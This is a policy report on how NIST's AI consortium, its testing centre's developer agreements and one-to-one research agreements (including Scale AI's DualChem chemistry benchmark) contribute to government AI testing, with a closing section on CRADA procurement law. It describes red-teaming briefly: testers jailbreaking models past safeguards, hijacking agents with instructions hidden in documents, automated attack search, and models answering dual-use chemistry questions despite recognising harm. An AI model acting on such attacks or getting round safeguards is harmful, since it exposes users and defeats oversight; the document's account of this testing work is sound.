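| Access to models | A developer lends NIST an unreleased version without safeguards | None found |
| Computing power | A cloud company lets NIST run the model thousands of times for free | None found |
| Test runs | Members put the questions to the model and record its scores | None found |

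Members may have contributed to testing without leaving a public record, because much of what they share with NIST is confidential. But a cloud company that had given NIST free computing time in 2024 would have had good reason to advertise it.

Test runs look especially unlikely. In 2023 NIST said that the consortium would promote "the assessment and evaluation of test systems and prototypes". The amended agreement of 2026 contains a statement for members to use in public, which according to NIST includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". That sentence is presumably meant to stop companies from advertising their membership as proof that a product passed a government test. It leaves room for work on research prototypes and may not describe what happened in 2024, but it suggests that the consortium will not test the chatbots that companies sell.

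### What members presented in December 2024

The fullest account of the consortium's first year is NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, a short summary of a meeting at the University of Maryland. Members had previously met only online, according to GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2025). NIST named three pieces of work that members presented.

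One result was a voluntary reporting template to go with NIST's guidance on generative AI. Members reported findings on how organisations could use it to share data and analysis about their risk management. A company might use such a template to explain how it checks a model before release, but filling it in would not test the model.

The work on chemical and biological misuse came closer to testing. Members looked for ways to improve evaluations of whether a large general-purpose model could help someone cause harm with chemical or biological agents. They reported on how to assess a model's capabilities, design the evaluation, and work out who might misuse the model and by what steps (threat modelling).

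A small government office would struggle to solve these problems alone. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline mainly for developers, explains some of the difficulties. Information about these weapons may be closely guarded, so an organisation testing a model may not be able to reach the experts it needs. Testers can't safely or ethically act out a real attack from start to finish. A model may also appear dangerous on an inexpensive benchmark but not in a more realistic test.

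NIST's summary lists the topics of members' conclusions but not the conclusions themselves, so outsiders can't tell whether members worked out when a benchmark that takes few resources to run is good enough. Doing so would have saved NIST a great deal of effort.

The remaining presentation covered safeguards on models that developers offer as an online service. Members assessed how hard it is to prevent deliberate misuse and suggested next steps. A red team could use such an assessment to decide what to attack, but NIST did not report that members had attacked any model.

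NIST gave these three as examples, so members may have presented more. But the agency was trying to show a year's progress, so it would probably have mentioned a shared benchmark or a round of test results if there had been one. NIST said in the headline that the meeting had outlined research priorities for 2025, but it did not list them.

FedScoop slightly overstated its case when it reported in May 2026 that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's work. NIST had published the plenary summary 17 months earlier, and the public 2023 agreement described the five working groups. FedScoop's description seems fair for anything more detailed, such as minutes or finished products.

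The date of the plenary is uncertain. NIST gave it as 7 December 2024, while *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024) gave it as 3 December. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because 7 December was a Saturday.

### Tracing the five working groups

NIST did not say which working group each presentation came from, so the matches below are based mainly on the subjects of the groups, the presentations and NIST's publications.

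| Working group | NIST publication on a related subject | Work that NIST named at the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), July 2024 | Reporting template |
| Synthetic content | Report on synthetic content (AI 100-4), November 2024 | None |
| Capability evaluations | Guidelines on misuse (AI 800-1), drafts of July 2024 and January 2025 | Probably chemical and biological misuse |
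| Red-teaming | Guidelines on misuse (AI 800-1) | None, unless the safeguards work belongs here |
| Safety and security | Guidelines on misuse (AI 800-1) | Probably safeguards |

The chemical and biological work may have come from a smaller unit within the consortium. When NIST announced six new task groups in May 2026, it described only one, the Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, as a restart of a group from the consortium's earlier period. NIST may have found this group's work more useful than the rest, or the subject may have best fitted the new administration's priorities.

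The synthetic content group's work is the hardest to trace. NIST published a long report on synthetic content a few weeks before the plenary but named no work on the subject at the meeting. The group may have finished its part by then, or it may have contributed little to the report, and NIST's acknowledgments don't make clear which.

### Whom NIST credited

Consortium members could influence a NIST document by working on it through the consortium or by sending in public comments, as anyone could. In its 2024 documents, NIST explicitly credited only public contributions and its own staff and guest researchers.

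NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, describes twelve kinds of risk and suggests actions to manage them. In the acknowledgments, NIST thanked "the community", a list of staff and guest researchers, and the Generative AI Public Working Group. NIST named the consortium on the same page, but only in a general description of its AI work.

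The Public Working Group was separate from the consortium's own group on generative AI, though the two are easy to confuse. NIST (2024) dated the Public Working Group's start to June 2023, about eight months before NIST announced the consortium's members. It was an open process in an online workspace and concentrated on governance, the origins of content, incident disclosure and testing before release. So even the Profile's advice on testing can be traced to a group outside the consortium.

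NIST had written nearly all of this acknowledgment by April 2024, when it released a draft of the Profile and the consortium was less than three months old. NIST already thanked the Public Working Group in that draft, and by July it had added only Jesse Dunietz to the list of staff and guest researchers. If consortium members shaped the text between April and July, NIST did not say so in the acknowledgment.

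NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) reviews ways to label AI-generated material, detect it and trace its origin. It also covers how to test these techniques, and warns that nobody has fully examined how well many of them work. NIST again thanked "the community" along with its staff and guest researchers. It said the report reflected public feedback and talks with stakeholders, including respondents to a public request for information.

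Those descriptions could easily include consortium members. Adobe, for example, leads an industry initiative on authenticating digital content. When it joined the consortium, it said it looked forward to helping develop guidance and tools on the subject. NIST published its report nine months later. Adobe may have contributed to it through the consortium or through public comments, or may not have contributed at all.

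The guidelines on misuse went through two public drafts. NIST announced the second in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, where it credited feedback from more than 70 experts who responded during the public comment period. The announcement did not mention the consortium.

Comments on the first draft suggest that the consortium had played little part in it. According to Abbate and Lekas's *Why the NIST AISI Guidance on Managing Misuse Risk Could Benefit*, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked the institute in September 2024 to take the draft to the appropriate consortium task force, where members could use their expertise to improve it. The association would have had less reason to ask for this if members had already worked through the draft together. But it described what it wanted as "additional input", so some members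 may have contributed earlier.

Members also used the public route. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, mentioned its consortium membership in its comments on the misuse guidelines. It had also given feedback on the Generative AI Profile and answered NIST's request for information about the executive order. Researchers at TRAILS, the university institute that hosted the plenary, had also answered a request from NIST, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Joins National Consortium Dedicated to Improving AI Trustworthiness and Safety*. NIST could therefore have received the same advice from one organisation twice, through the consortium and through the public route.

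### What members said about their own work

Members have said more about what they hoped to contribute than about what they contributed. In early 2024 NIST collected their statements on joining. Civic Hacker, a software company, was unusually specific, saying it was contributing "personnel, software, prototypes, and memos" on a range of technical topics. The company did not say what the software did, and NIST does not appear to have said whether it used any of the software.

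Citadel AI offered its technology and expertise. It also mentioned LangCheck, a toolkit it maintains for evaluating applications built on language models. The toolkit is open source, so NIST could have used it even if Citadel AI had never joined. METR's chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, said she was excited to support the consortium's work on evaluation science, but did not promise a particular benchmark.

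Members' accounts of the plenary are no more specific about results. Werner, writing for BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, said members had worked directly with NIST staff and discussed lessons from the year. BABL AI's representative, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, praised the consortium as "a persistent space for outside organizations to collaborate". Werner also said 280 organisations were represented. NIST gave the total membership as more than 290 but no attendance figure, so Werner may have used an older membership count.

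George Washington University held a reception for members the evening before. Zoe Szajnfarber, who directs the university's trustworthy AI initiative, said many members had joined to help create early governance structures for AI. Her students presented research on subjects such as companion robots for children with autism and an AI mentor for university courses. One student said he had received good feedback at events like this.

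Such meetings can help later testing, for example if a biologist meets an engineer who can automate a benchmark. But neither BABL AI nor the university described a test, dataset or method that came out of the consortium, or reported how many hours its staff had given. Both were publicising their involvement, so they would probably have mentioned any concrete result they were free to discuss.

### A slide about private benchmarks

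The best evidence that members supplied actual test material is a slide from NIST's presentation to its outside advisers in March 2026. On it, NIST listed what its testing centre gained from different types of agreement. One row combined CRADAs with "DTAs", which probably stands for data transfer agreements. It named three benefits:

- access to private benchmarks
- access to proprietary data that helps the centre track the spread of AI
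- the ability to share benchmarks that the centre has improved

In the same row, NIST named seven partners: METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois and CSIS, a policy research organisation. It then added "and more, plus 290+ organizations via the AI Consortium CRADA".

The consortium's 290 member organisations almost certainly did not all open their private benchmarks to NIST, since they include a seed company and a public library. The slide does not show that even one benchmark came through the consortium. At least four of the seven named partners (METR, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon and Illinois) had also joined the consortium, but NIST did not say which agreement each had used to share what.

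If METR gave the centre a private set of tasks, it more likely did so under a separate agreement than as a consortium member. NIST might have shared tasks given through the consortium with other members, including AI developers. A separate agreement could keep them between METR and the centre. NIST also listed these partners by name, apart from the consortium, which supports this reading.

The consortium agreement may be more useful for the third benefit. If the centre finds and fixes mistakes in a benchmark, it could readily send the corrected version to hundreds of organisations under a common agreement. Members would then receive test material from NIST, and the benefit to government testing would be indirect.

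The slide lists privileged access to models in a different row, under the agreements the centre signs with developers and other government bodies. When NIST listed its assignments under the AI Action Plan, it grouped the consortium with other stakeholder work, such as workshops and webinars, and put model evaluations under research and testing.

The centre also built some tests itself. To study whether attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, the centre made a copy of Google's suite of office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files and data points. Another of its systems automatically searches for the most effective attacks on a model. NIST did not mention the consortium in connection with either project.

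### ARIA and the "zero drafts"

Two NIST programmes could give members a larger role in testing. One is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which gives organisations resources to evaluate their AI systems. NIST described ARIA to its advisers in March 2026 without mentioning the consortium. Two months later, it assigned one of the new task groups to help develop a set of tools for the programme, with a focus on annotation.

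Annotation usually means reading records of how an AI system behaved and labeling what they contain, such as a false statement or a harmful answer. It takes a lot of time, so a large unpaid group could help a lot. If two people each spent ten minutes on every conversation in a set of 1,000, the work would take about 333 hours, or less than seven hours for each of fifty members. They would need common instructions and some training, because otherwise one member might label an answer harmful when another would not.

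The other programme produces "zero drafts", early versions of technical standards that NIST writes with outside help and then passes to private standards bodies. By March 2026 NIST had released outlines of two for public comment, one on how to test and evaluate AI systems and the other on how to document datasets and models. NIST has since given the consortium a task group on each subject.

The programme existed before NIST created these task groups, so they can't take credit for starting it. Members may have contributed to the outlines in some other way, but NIST told its advisers only about the public comments. The full drafts will be a better test of what the consortium adds. NIST expected the groups to begin their main work in August 2026, which has left them little time to finish a standard or a set of tools. Anything they finish should be easier to trace than the 2024 work, because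 NIST has said in advance which group is responsible for what.

### What would NIST have written anyway?

NIST would almost certainly have produced the three 2024 documents without a consortium, because President Biden's executive order had already assigned it the work.

NIST also kept publishing on evaluation while the consortium was quiet. By March 2026 it had released draft guidelines on automated evaluations, as well as publications on statistical models for evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release. Members may have influenced some of this work earlier, but NIST did not need an active consortium to publish it.

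It is harder to tell whether the consortium improved any of NIST's documents. Public comments can at least be compared with what NIST did next. The Software & Information Industry Association asked the institute to consider a framework based on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to what people could already do without it. It also asked for more attention to companies other than the original developers. The second draft of the misuse guidelines put more emphasis on marginal risk and added advice for cloud providers, app makers and others, though other commenters may have asked for the same changes.

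There is no comparable record of whether the institute used advice that members gave inside the consortium. In early December 2024, members presented their conclusions on chemical and biological misuse. On 15 January 2025, the institute released the second draft with a new 16-page appendix on that subject. Its staff may have drawn on the members' conclusions, but they may instead have relied on public comments or written most of the appendix before the meeting. Since staff and members had been working together, some of the ideas that members presented could also have come from the institute.

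The reporting template can more plausibly be credited to the consortium, because NIST presented the findings as the members'. NIST could have designed a form without the members, but it would have struggled to learn what companies were willing to report without asking them, and the consortium gave it a group that had already agreed to help.

Still, NIST can get a lot of advice without a research agreement. Its request for information on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions, well above the number of consortium members. More than 1,700 people registered for its March 2026 webinar on AI standards.

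The consortium's main advantage over these open channels is that members can tell NIST things in confidence. The institute warned people who commented on the misuse guidelines that it might release their comments under the Freedom of Information Act. Suppose a developer discovers that a popular biology benchmark gives misleading scores, but can only prove it with results from an unreleased model. The developer would be unwise to put those results in a public comment, but the consortium agreement would protect them if they qualified as proprietary information. Such a warning could keep NIST from relying on a bad test, and the public would probably never learn that a member had given it.

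## Which testing needed separate agreements, and what did those produce?

Clause 4.6 of the 2023 consortium agreement excludes test results on specific models when those results raise national security concerns. NIST and the member must handle such results under a separate agreement. For example, a developer can use the consortium to warn NIST, in confidence, that a biology benchmark gives misleading scores, but NIST needs a separate agreement to test whether that developer's model can explain how to make a biological weapon.

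NIST's testing centre has used two kinds of separate agreement. Under a developer agreement, which is a memorandum of understanding, an AI company gives the centre access to its models. Under a one-to-one research agreement, the centre works with a single outside organisation, often one that writes tests. Nearly all the publicly known government testing came from developer agreements. The one-to-one agreements have led to one public benchmark, which took about 20 months.

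### The national security exclusion

The exclusion covers results, so members could still work on methods. For example, the 2023 working group on capability evaluations could discuss how to score a model's attempt to break into a power company's network. If the group then tried the method on a named model and the model succeeded, the finding would have to be handled outside the consortium.

Under the ordinary rules, NIST would have shared that finding with the other members, who include the developer's competitors and foreign organisations, and prepared it for joint publication. NIST could hardly send all of them a description of a model's most dangerous abilities, and a developer that expected it to would not have handed over the model.

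The exclusion makes it harder to write a good benchmark. Authors normally try their questions on several models to find questions that every model gets right or that experts can read in two ways. Each trial produces results on specific models, and nobody knows beforehand whether those results will be alarming. Members could use older, weaker models for the trials, but then the finished test might be too easy for the models that worry NIST. If they instead sent the questions to the centre for its staff to run, they might never learn how well the questions worked.

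The public statement that NIST wrote for members goes further than clause 4.6. It rules out evaluating any commercial product within the consortium, whether or not the results matter to national security. For example, a test of how often a shopping chatbot invents prices would also have to happen outside the consortium.

The May 2026 notice allows separate national security groups, which may let members with the right expertise and security arrangements contribute to some of this work inside the consortium. Under the 2023 agreement, that work would have been done elsewhere. But the notice applies only "if" NIST and eligible members take up such research, according to PolicyRisk, and NIST does not appear to have announced a group. It is also unclear whether the amended agreement still includes clause 4.6.

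None of the six task groups that NIST described in July 2026 has the job of testing particular models for dangerous abilities. The chemical and biological group will "share insights" on new approaches to measurement. Another group, BENGAL, will work with IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It will study problems such as faulty reasoning, leaks of sensitive information and vulnerability to attack, so that analysts can use language models with more confidence. This is national security work, but it examines whether a model is reliable enough for the government to use, while the tests under developer agreements mostly examine what someone else could do with the model.

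### Who runs the sensitive tests

The centre's own staff do the testing. Its chemistry and biology team develops, runs and interprets the evaluations in that field, and creates benchmarks to track the progress of specialised scientific models. NIST says the team also consults experts in government, the AI industry and evaluation organisations, so consortium members may well advise it. The cyber team tests whether models can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, sometimes with a person helping the model.

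The centre can turn to other agencies for expertise it lacks. It chairs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) task force, whose members in March 2026 were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. NIST told its advisers that the task force carries out evaluations with experts from these agencies and passes the findings to security officials who can use them.

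This makes the consortium less necessary for the most sensitive work. A government weapons chemist already has a security clearance and may know things no university chemist is allowed to know. But the agencies have other work, and a few specialists can't write every test. The centre could still use outside experts for the large part of the job that involves no classified information.

### What developers agreed to provide

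The centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first developer agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It would also do research with the companies on how to measure and reduce risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

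By March 2026, NIST was listing three benefits of these memoranda: privileged access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service.

The waiver matters because a developer's terms normally forbid jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into doing what its safeguards should prevent. Users who try it can lose their accounts, but the centre's testers have to do it repeatedly. In the earlier virus example, the testers can use a version without safeguards to find out what information the model can provide, then try to jailbreak the version the public will get to see how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain that information. If the model can provide a lot and the safeguards break within an hour, the developer needs to know before release.

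Confidentiality makes the developer more receptive to the findings. NIST said the exchange of results was meant to improve safeguards and evaluation methods. A company would have less reason to supply its model early if it expected the government to publicize its failed safeguards. But confidentiality also means that customers and other researchers may never see the results.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the work would include testing the company's most advanced models and assessing their safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the British institute.

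In the May announcement, NIST said that earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directives, but it did not name the companies. Fox Business took them to be Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*) took them to be OpenAI and Anthropic, which seems more likely because those were the agreements NIST had announced in 2024. But NIST's March slide counted three memoranda with leading developers when only two were widely known, so Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI may already have signed one.

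The agreements are voluntary. NIST does not appear to have published their full text, so outsiders can't tell how much notice a developer must give before it stops providing models, or whether it has promised to provide every major model. Memoranda of understanding often record the parties' intentions without creating duties a court would enforce. The centre's position is also insecure because, as of May 2026, Congress had not passed a law to make it permanent, though some members had drafted bills.

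Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can take part in testing while in dispute with the government as a customer. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government. Tom's Hardware nevertheless listed Anthropic among the companies that had renegotiated their testing agreements. The dispute did affect the centre's leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials had been worried about his ties to the company.

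### More than 40 evaluations

NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if they all took place after the first agreements in August 2024. This is by far the largest output from any of the arrangements and the main evidence that a government office can get access to leading models without buying anything.

The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST has not published a list of them. One evaluation might be a week of automated questions or two months of attempts to break into a simulated network. If the centre tests a model separately for cyber, chemical and biological abilities, it might count one evaluation or three. NIST also didn't say how many of the 40 took place before release, when the results could still have changed what the developer did.

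At least one result came less than three months after the first agreements. In November 2024, the American and British institutes released a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

The centre can also test some models without any agreement. It has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run. A tester with a copy of a model can try to remove its safeguards without the developer's help. Developer agreements are most useful for models that companies keep on their own servers, including most of the leading American ones.

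Since June 2026, outsiders have been able to see less of what the testing finds. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources also said the White House had told the centre to take down its announcement of the three May agreements. The centre was still testing models and working with other agencies.

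Testing of cyber abilities needed separate agreements because a new executive order, number 14409, gives national security agencies their own process for it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that officials will build a classified benchmark and the director of the NSA will decide which models cross its threshold. Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

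A developer could therefore face two voluntary government tests of the same model's hacking skills, one by NIST's centre under a memorandum and one under the order. It isn't clear how the two fit together. Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the order gave work the centre was already doing to a new group, and that OpenAI and other companies had talked to the administration about preserving the centre's power. Those companies already know the centre's staff and methods, and they may worry that security officials would delay their releases.

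Under either process, the tester depends on the developer for access, and consortium membership doesn't provide it. A university with an excellent hacking benchmark can't use it on an unreleased model unless the developer agrees or the centre runs it for them. The centre needs good benchmarks for the models it receives, and it has looked for some through one-to-one research agreements.

### Scale AI's agreement

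Scale AI, which mainly supplies data for training AI models and also evaluates models, announced a partnership with the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The agreement is a CRADA between NIST and Scale alone.

The original plan, according to Scale AI, was for its research laboratory and the institute to jointly develop new evaluations, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models once and, if they wished, share the results with AI safety institutes around the world. FedScoop described Scale as the first outside evaluator the institute had authorised to assess models on its behalf.

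Scale argued that this would spare governments the expense of building their own testing facilities, which it thought would fail to keep up with demand. The argument is somewhat persuasive given how small the centre is, but Scale also wanted to do the testing. The plan offered small developers a new route into government testing, since the institute had signed agreements only with two of the largest companies.

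There is no public sign that any developer has used this route. Scale promised more details "in the coming weeks", but the next major public result, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came on 28 October 2026.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, explained the change of subject in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The centre could therefore direct a company's work toward something it needed without paying for it. Chemistry is also much more sensitive than coding or mathematics, which may partly explain why the work took 20 months, during which the centre changed its name twice.

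### What DualChem measures

The DualChem questions are deliberately dual-use, meaning they could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose. Instructions for purifying a compound, for example, might help a graduate student finish an experiment or help someone make a poison. Many older safety tests instead use plainly harmful requests, so a model can do well on them by refusing anything that sounds like a weapon.

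Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis, purification and information management. Evaluators with doctorate-level training reviewed each one. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, said that the centre and other government experts had "informed the scope and question taxonomy", meaning they helped decide what to cover and how to sort the questions. She did not mention government staff writing any questions.

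Scale then tested more than 30 leading models. On average they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what a model would score by guessing. Guessing would give 25% if each question had four options, but Sehwag did not describe the questions' format.

Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. They scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one, an increase of about half. This is the more useful result for a government office because it comes closer to measuring what a model adds to a person's abilities.

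The result is still far from showing a real threat. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to see how much a "novice" could gain, but someone with a chemistry degree is not really a novice. A person with no training might gain more or be unable to use the help at all. The participants answered questions and, as far as Scale has said, did not make anything in a laboratory. Even with a model's help, they scored slightly below the average model working alone. They may have overruled correct answers or asked the model poor questions, but they may also have been tested on different questions or used a weaker model.

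The most worrying finding was that models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and then answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected them to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. The models' ratings of how dangerous each question was also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. A developer that relies on its model to detect danger and refuse has good reason to look at these results, although refusing every ambiguous question would make the model useless to honest chemists.

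DualChem's main advantage for the government may be that its questions are not public. Fenkell said that Scale had held the data back so that models could not have seen the test before. Keeping the data private is easier with one partner than in a consortium that includes the companies being tested.

It is unclear whether the centre has used DualChem. Scale ran the tests on the 30 models it reported. Fenkell called the benchmark "another tool" for the government. The centre could presumably run it on unreleased models it can access through its agreements with developers, but the results would probably stay confidential.

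### Who paid, and what did Scale gain?

Neither Sehwag nor FedScoop said who paid for the benchmark. NIST could not legally pay Scale under the research agreement, so Scale most likely paid for its own staff, the chemists and the human participants. Another agency or a philanthropic funder could have contributed separately, but nothing public suggests that one did.

If each of the 600 questions took five hours to write and one hour to review, they would have needed 3,600 hours of expert work. At $100 an hour, that comes to $360,000, not counting the cost of running the models and the study with people. The real figure could easily be half or double that, but either way it would have been a noticeable expense for an office with a budget of about $10 million a year.

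In return, Scale learned from government specialists which chemical questions matter, which is hard for a private company to find out alone. It could also present itself as the centre's partner on the first benchmark of its kind. Scale published a research paper and an announcement, and the announcement appears on the website where it sells its data and evaluation services.

The company also hopes for more work. Fenkell called the project a possible "blueprint" and said Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about. Scale would have to keep funding these projects itself, or an agency would have to buy them. Scale has sold this kind of work before, under a one-year contract the Defense Department gave it in 2024 to develop a way of testing large language models. An unpaid project can be a good investment for a company that wants the next contract,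 but a university or small non-profit may have no such contract to pursue.

Scale's other business is a reason for some caution. The companies whose models it tests are potential customers for its training data, and they would most value data that raises their scores. There is no evidence that Scale has misused DualChem questions to make such data, but a government that relies on the benchmark should know which Scale employees can see the questions and whether any of them also work on data for developers. An outside check of the results would also help, since almost all public information about the project comes from Scale.

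### OpenMined and tests that nobody has to hand over

The centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for computing on data held by different organisations. NIST announced the agreement on 27 March in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The centre and OpenMined will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential.

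This could help the non-profit in the earlier example, which did not want developers to see its 300 private hacking tasks. A developer with an unreleased model, in turn, does not want to send it to a non-profit. With suitable software, each side could keep its own property, approve in advance what the test would compute, and receive only the agreed results. OpenMined's main program for this kind of work is PySyft, which NIST plans to use in the research.

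Keeping the tasks secret is difficult because someone usually needs to look at more than the score. If 20 of the 300 tasks contain mistakes, no one could tell from a final result of 61%. The problem is worse with agents, because the step-by-step record the evaluator needs would give away much of the task. The partners would have to find out how much an evaluator can see before the secrecy stops being useful.

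PySyft is open source, so NIST could have used it without signing anything. The agreement adds joint work with its developers and a legal basis for sharing confidential material during that work. NIST expects the research to inform its security work, voluntary standards, and the measurement of AI's effects on productivity. It has not announced any results, but the project was only seven months old when Scale released DualChem, so the lack of results is not a sign of failure.

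### METR, RAND and SecureBio

Much less is public about the other three evaluators. NIST's March 2026 slide, discussed earlier, did not show which of them had signed CRADAs and which had signed "DTAs", probably data transfer agreements. A data transfer agreement might cover little more than sending a file of test questions, while a CRADA would commit both sides to do research together.

The partners' specialities give some idea of what they might provide. SecureBio could offer tests of biological knowledge, and METR could offer long tasks for AI agents. RAND's contribution is harder to guess because it does policy research on many security subjects. Some partners may have supplied data on the spread of AI and no tests.

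NIST does not appear to have announced these partnerships individually, as it did with OpenMined, or to have named a benchmark that came from any of them. DualChem is therefore the only public example of what an evaluator has produced with the centre under a one-to-one research agreement. The centre may still be using the other partners' tests regularly. Both sides have a reason to say little, because a private benchmark loses some of its value if developers know about it in advance.

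### The three kinds of agreement compared

An organisation with something to offer the centre may be able to join the consortium or ask for its own research agreement, and some have done both. Developer agreements are open only to companies with models the centre wants to test.

| | Consortium agreement | One-to-one research agreement | Developer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | NIST and each of more than 280 organisations, on the same terms | NIST and one organisation, such as Scale AI or OpenMined | NIST's testing centre and one developer: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI or xAI |
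| What the outside party gives | Staff time, expertise, data or software | Private benchmarks, data, software or expert work | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards, and permission to jailbreak them |
| What NIST gives | Staff time, a place in the task groups and a share in joint results | Staff time, advice from government experts and, in some cases, corrected benchmarks | Confidential test results and suggestions for better safeguards |
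| Money | NIST pays members nothing; the 2023 template has a $1,000 annual fee | NIST pays the partner nothing; Scale probably covered its own costs | No payments announced in either direction |
| Publicity | Members may use one approved statement | Varies: Scale published its results and gave interviews, while METR's, RAND's and SecureBio's work is not public | NIST announced the agreements, but most results are confidential, and officials reportedly stopped the centre's public assessments in June 2026 |
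| Known output | Advice on methods and a reporting template; no documented test runs | DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models |

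## What can such an agreement not legally buy?

NIST can't use a research agreement to pay for goods or work. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, a federal laboratory may contribute most kinds of resources to joint research, "but not funds to non-Federal parties".

The wording has no exception for small sums or for a partner's out-of-pocket costs. NIST could let a university use $50,000 worth of time on NIST's computers for free, but it couldn't give the university $50,000 to rent computer time elsewhere.

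Congress added that nothing in the section was meant to limit an agency's existing powers, so NIST can still pay the same university through a grant or a contract. NIST must choose the right legal instrument for each piece of work.

### Research or purchase

Sections 6303 to 6305 of title 31 tell agencies which instrument to use. The choice depends on the agency's principal purpose.

| Instrument | What the agency mainly wants | Example in AI testing |
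|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract (section 6303) | Property or services for the government's direct benefit or use | A firm tests a particular model and delivers a report to the centre by Friday |
| Grant (section 6304) | To support outside work for a public purpose, without taking a substantial part in it | NIST gives a university money to study how to test models |
| Cooperative agreement (section 6305) | To support outside work for a public purpose and take a substantial part in it | NIST gives a university money for the study, and NIST scientists work on it too |
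| CRADA (section 3710a of title 15) | Specified research with an outside party that fits the laboratory's mission | The university and NIST do the study together, and NIST pays the university nothing |

The government usually benefits from joint research too, so whether work belongs under a CRADA or a procurement contract depends on its main aim, as in the earlier example of the virology questions. If NIST already has a way to score answers and wants someone to apply it to 30 models, it is probably acquiring a service, even if the other party agrees to work for free.

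The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's contracting staff, warns in its *Contracting Cone* that an agency should not use a CRADA to get around procurement rules when it mainly wants to acquire something. An agency in doubt can always use a procurement contract, because section 6303 also allows one whenever the agency decides it is appropriate.

### The Chem Service case

The fullest court opinion on a CRADA challenged as disguised procurement concerned laboratory chemicals. An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) laboratory in Cincinnati ran a repository of reference materials, very pure chemicals that other laboratories use to calibrate their instruments. In 1989 the EPA hired the company NSI under an ordinary procurement contract to produce, test and distribute them.

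In January 1991 the laboratory also signed a CRADA with NSI, and it made similar agreements with Ultra Scientific and Spex Industries over the next few months. The EPA had previously given the materials away. Under the CRADA, the EPA would distribute one more year's supply for free, after which NSI could sell them and pay the EPA a percentage of the receipts.

Chem Service, which sold competing chemicals, sued to stop the EPA from carrying out the disputed parts of the agreements. It argued that NSI and Spex were making the materials with existing technology rather than doing research, so the agreements were procurement contracts and the EPA should have followed the rules on competition. Chem Service also argued that allowing the firms to sell the materials gave them government funding.

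The trial court dismissed the case without deciding any of this. It held that Chem Service had no right to sue because Congress had created CRADAs to make the whole economy more competitive, not to protect individual firms from their rivals.

The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reversed that part of the decision. Judge Roth (1993), in *Chem Service, Inc. v. Environmental Monitoring Systems Laboratory-Cincinnati*, wrote that "Congress did not intend that CRADAs be used to circumvent the nation's procurement laws". Since Congress had excluded procurement contracts from the definition of a CRADA, a company that might have bid for the work could challenge the agreement. The court saw a substantial question about the NSI agreement because the 1989 contract and the CRADA were both for maintaining the same repository. All three judges agreed on this, but they split over a separate complaint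 about the EPA's certification labels, which the majority rejected.

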